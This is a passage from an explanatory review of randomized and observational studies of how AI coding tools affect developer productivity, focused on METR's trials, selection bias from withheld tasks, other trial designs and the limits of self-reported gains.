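| Three that the developer withholds | 6 | 1.5 | 75% less time |
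| All ten | 20 | 16.2 | 19% less time |

AI saves this developer 19% of their time overall, but a trial of the submitted tasks would show a 5% slowdown. Assignment is random and the estimate is correct for those seven tasks, but it is wrong for all of the developer's work. Collecting more tasks of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting that error. The same error occurs if the developers who benefit most don't take part.

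Dropping tasks after the coin flip causes a different problem, because the tasks in the two conditions are no longer comparable. One developer in the second trial completed none of their no-AI tasks. If developers abandon the longest of these tasks, the average time without AI falls, and AI looks less helpful than it is.

METR concludes that its estimates probably understate the benefit of AI, which assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI helps with most. The first trial showed that developers' expectations can be badly wrong, but people can overestimate AI's benefit on every task and still rank the tasks correctly. METR is therefore probably right about the direction of the bias, but the tasks developers submitted aren't enough to calculate its size.

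Time also became harder to measure because some developers started an AI agent on one task and worked on another while they waited. They found it difficult to say how long either task had taken.

The 19% slowdown from 2025 was measured among 16 developers using early-2025 models on code they knew unusually well, so it does not show how current tools affect productivity. By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier, and models have improved considerably since.

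### Designs that avoid the refusals

One alternative is to randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. This would prevent developers from saving particular tasks for AI, but METR expects even more people to refuse to participate. The design would also need more participants to detect the same effect. METR is also considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks that the researcher chooses.

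METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant used AI, either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants spent eight hours of active work on the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, making it about 1.8 times as fast.

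That figure compares two AI models on a single task. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 2.7 times as fast (1.5 × 1.8). If Opus 4.6 slowed them down, Fable 5 would make them less than 1.8 times as fast as they would be without AI. The pilot had no group working without AI, so its results can't show which is the case.

In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (2026), a one-day trial registered in August, Stanford researchers randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian IT company to no AI, a weaker model, or a choice of models that included stronger ones. The company removed everyone's existing AI access, and participants learned their condition only when they logged in, so the assignment could not affect who showed up. Hidden tests score the code. The same models also attempt every task alone, so the trial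 can measure human-AI synergy as well as how much AI helps people compared with working unaided.

The registration gives no results, but two design choices will affect how the trial's results should be interpreted. The researchers removed tasks that the strongest model solved at its first attempt, so the trial leaves out some of the work on which AI might save the most time, much as METR's developers did. They also put all 2,556 employees who do not normally write code in the AI groups, and assume that these employees would score zero without AI. If some could have solved a few tasks without AI, the trial will overstate their gain.

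### Trials that found gains

One of the largest reported gains comes from an early Copilot trial, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), which asked programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with Copilot took 55.8% less time, although with 95 participants the confidence interval runs from 21% to 89%. *Dear Diary* (2024) notes that the two groups did not differ significantly in how many people finished. Becker and colleagues object that the task is unlike most software work and that Copilot's training data probably contained many similar programs.

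Google's trial, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), used a more complex task of the kind its engineers do at work, and engineers with AI were about 21% faster. But they all did the same task, whereas METR's developers worked on problems they had chosen in code they had maintained for years.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. Developers who used an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more, which fits METR's suggestion that AI helps developers less when they know their code well. The trials took place in 2022 and 2023 with a version of Copilot based on GPT-3.5, according to InfoQ (2024). Like METR's first trial, they therefore provide little evidence about current tools.

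The 26% is also larger than a company's average gain across its whole staff would be. MIT Sloan reports that only about 60% of developers had adopted the tool after a year. If it raises their output by 26% and does nothing for the rest, average output rises by about 16%. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that access raised weekly pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review) by 13% to 22% at Microsoft and 8% to 9% at Accenture.

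Counting pull requests doesn't require developers to report how long they worked, but they can split the same work into more pull requests. To prevent this, METR defined its tasks before randomization. The table compares the trials with the largest recent observational study.

| Study | Tools and dates | Participants | Outcome | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot, 2022 | 95 programmers | Time to write a small web server | 56% less |
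| *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* | Copilot, 2022–2023 | 4,867 company developers | Tasks completed | 26% more |
| *How much does AI impact development speed?* | Three AI features, 2024 | 96 Google engineers | Time on one complex task | About 21% less |
| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Cursor with Claude, February–June 2025 | 16 open-source developers | Time on their own tasks | 19% more |
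| METR, second trial | Newer tools, including agents, from August 2025 | 10 returning and 47 new developers | Time on their own tasks | 18% and 4% less |
| METR, pilot | Fable 5 against Opus 4.6, 2026 | Researchers on a fixed task | Time to reach the same result | 1.8 times as fast as with the older model |
| Demirer and colleagues (not randomized) | Three generations of tools, 2022–2026 | More than 100,000 GitHub users | Code changes saved; software released | 180% more; 30% more |

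*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) matched people who adopted AI tools with similarly active users of the code-sharing site GitHub from a year earlier. Commits, the small batches of changes developers save as they work, rose by 180% with all three generations of tools, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%. Adopters may have differed from the earlier users in ways the matching missed, for example by taking up AI just as they began an ambitious project. Such differences could inflate all the gains, but they do not obviously explain why releases rose so much less than commits.

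Human review may be part of the reason. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI at different times. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. So a developer may be right to feel faster at writing code even though the team releases software only slightly faster. Asking that developer whether AI makes them "more productive" leaves it unclear whether the question is about writing code or releasing software. Researchers also use the word in many ways. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in studies of coding assistants, while individual studies typically used only five.

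Faster work could also leave problems for whoever maintains the code. Borg (2025) tested this by randomly assigning developers to extend programs that others had written with or without AI. The first group had worked about 31% faster with AI, though that comparison was not randomized. The developers who took over found neither kind of code clearly quicker to extend, and any difference was probably small. (Security flaws are a separate cost that completion times do not capture.)

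### What self-reports can be used for

In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Both can be true, because some of the speed-up may be on tasks that would not have been worth doing without AI, such as a dashboard that takes a researcher an hour to build instead of three days.

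The answers are still poor estimates of AI's effect. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. METR examined seven respondents who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions about value. It could see public work from only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

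Developers' ratings of AI tools can be right even when they disagree with measurements. In the *Dear Diary* trial at a large software company, developers' average rating of the tools' usefulness rose from 2.93 to 3.51 over three weeks. Company records showed no significant difference between the groups in code changes, pull requests or development time, according to *Academic Research on AI-Assisted Programming Productivity*. But a tool can be useful without saving time, and only 75% of participants kept to their assigned condition, which would have made any real difference harder to detect.

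Self-reports are better evidence about reliance than about productivity. A developer who believes that AI doubles their output will probably keep using it whether or not it does, so researchers who want to predict use need to know what people believe. METR's respondents said they would give up a median of 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence of what the tools are worth, partly because it had to estimate salaries, but the figure suggests how strongly people would resist losing them.

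Researchers can also ask participants about things they know directly, such as how long they worked, which tool they used and why they left a task out. By asking developers, METR learned that they were withholding the tasks they most wanted to do with AI, which its records of submitted tasks could not show.
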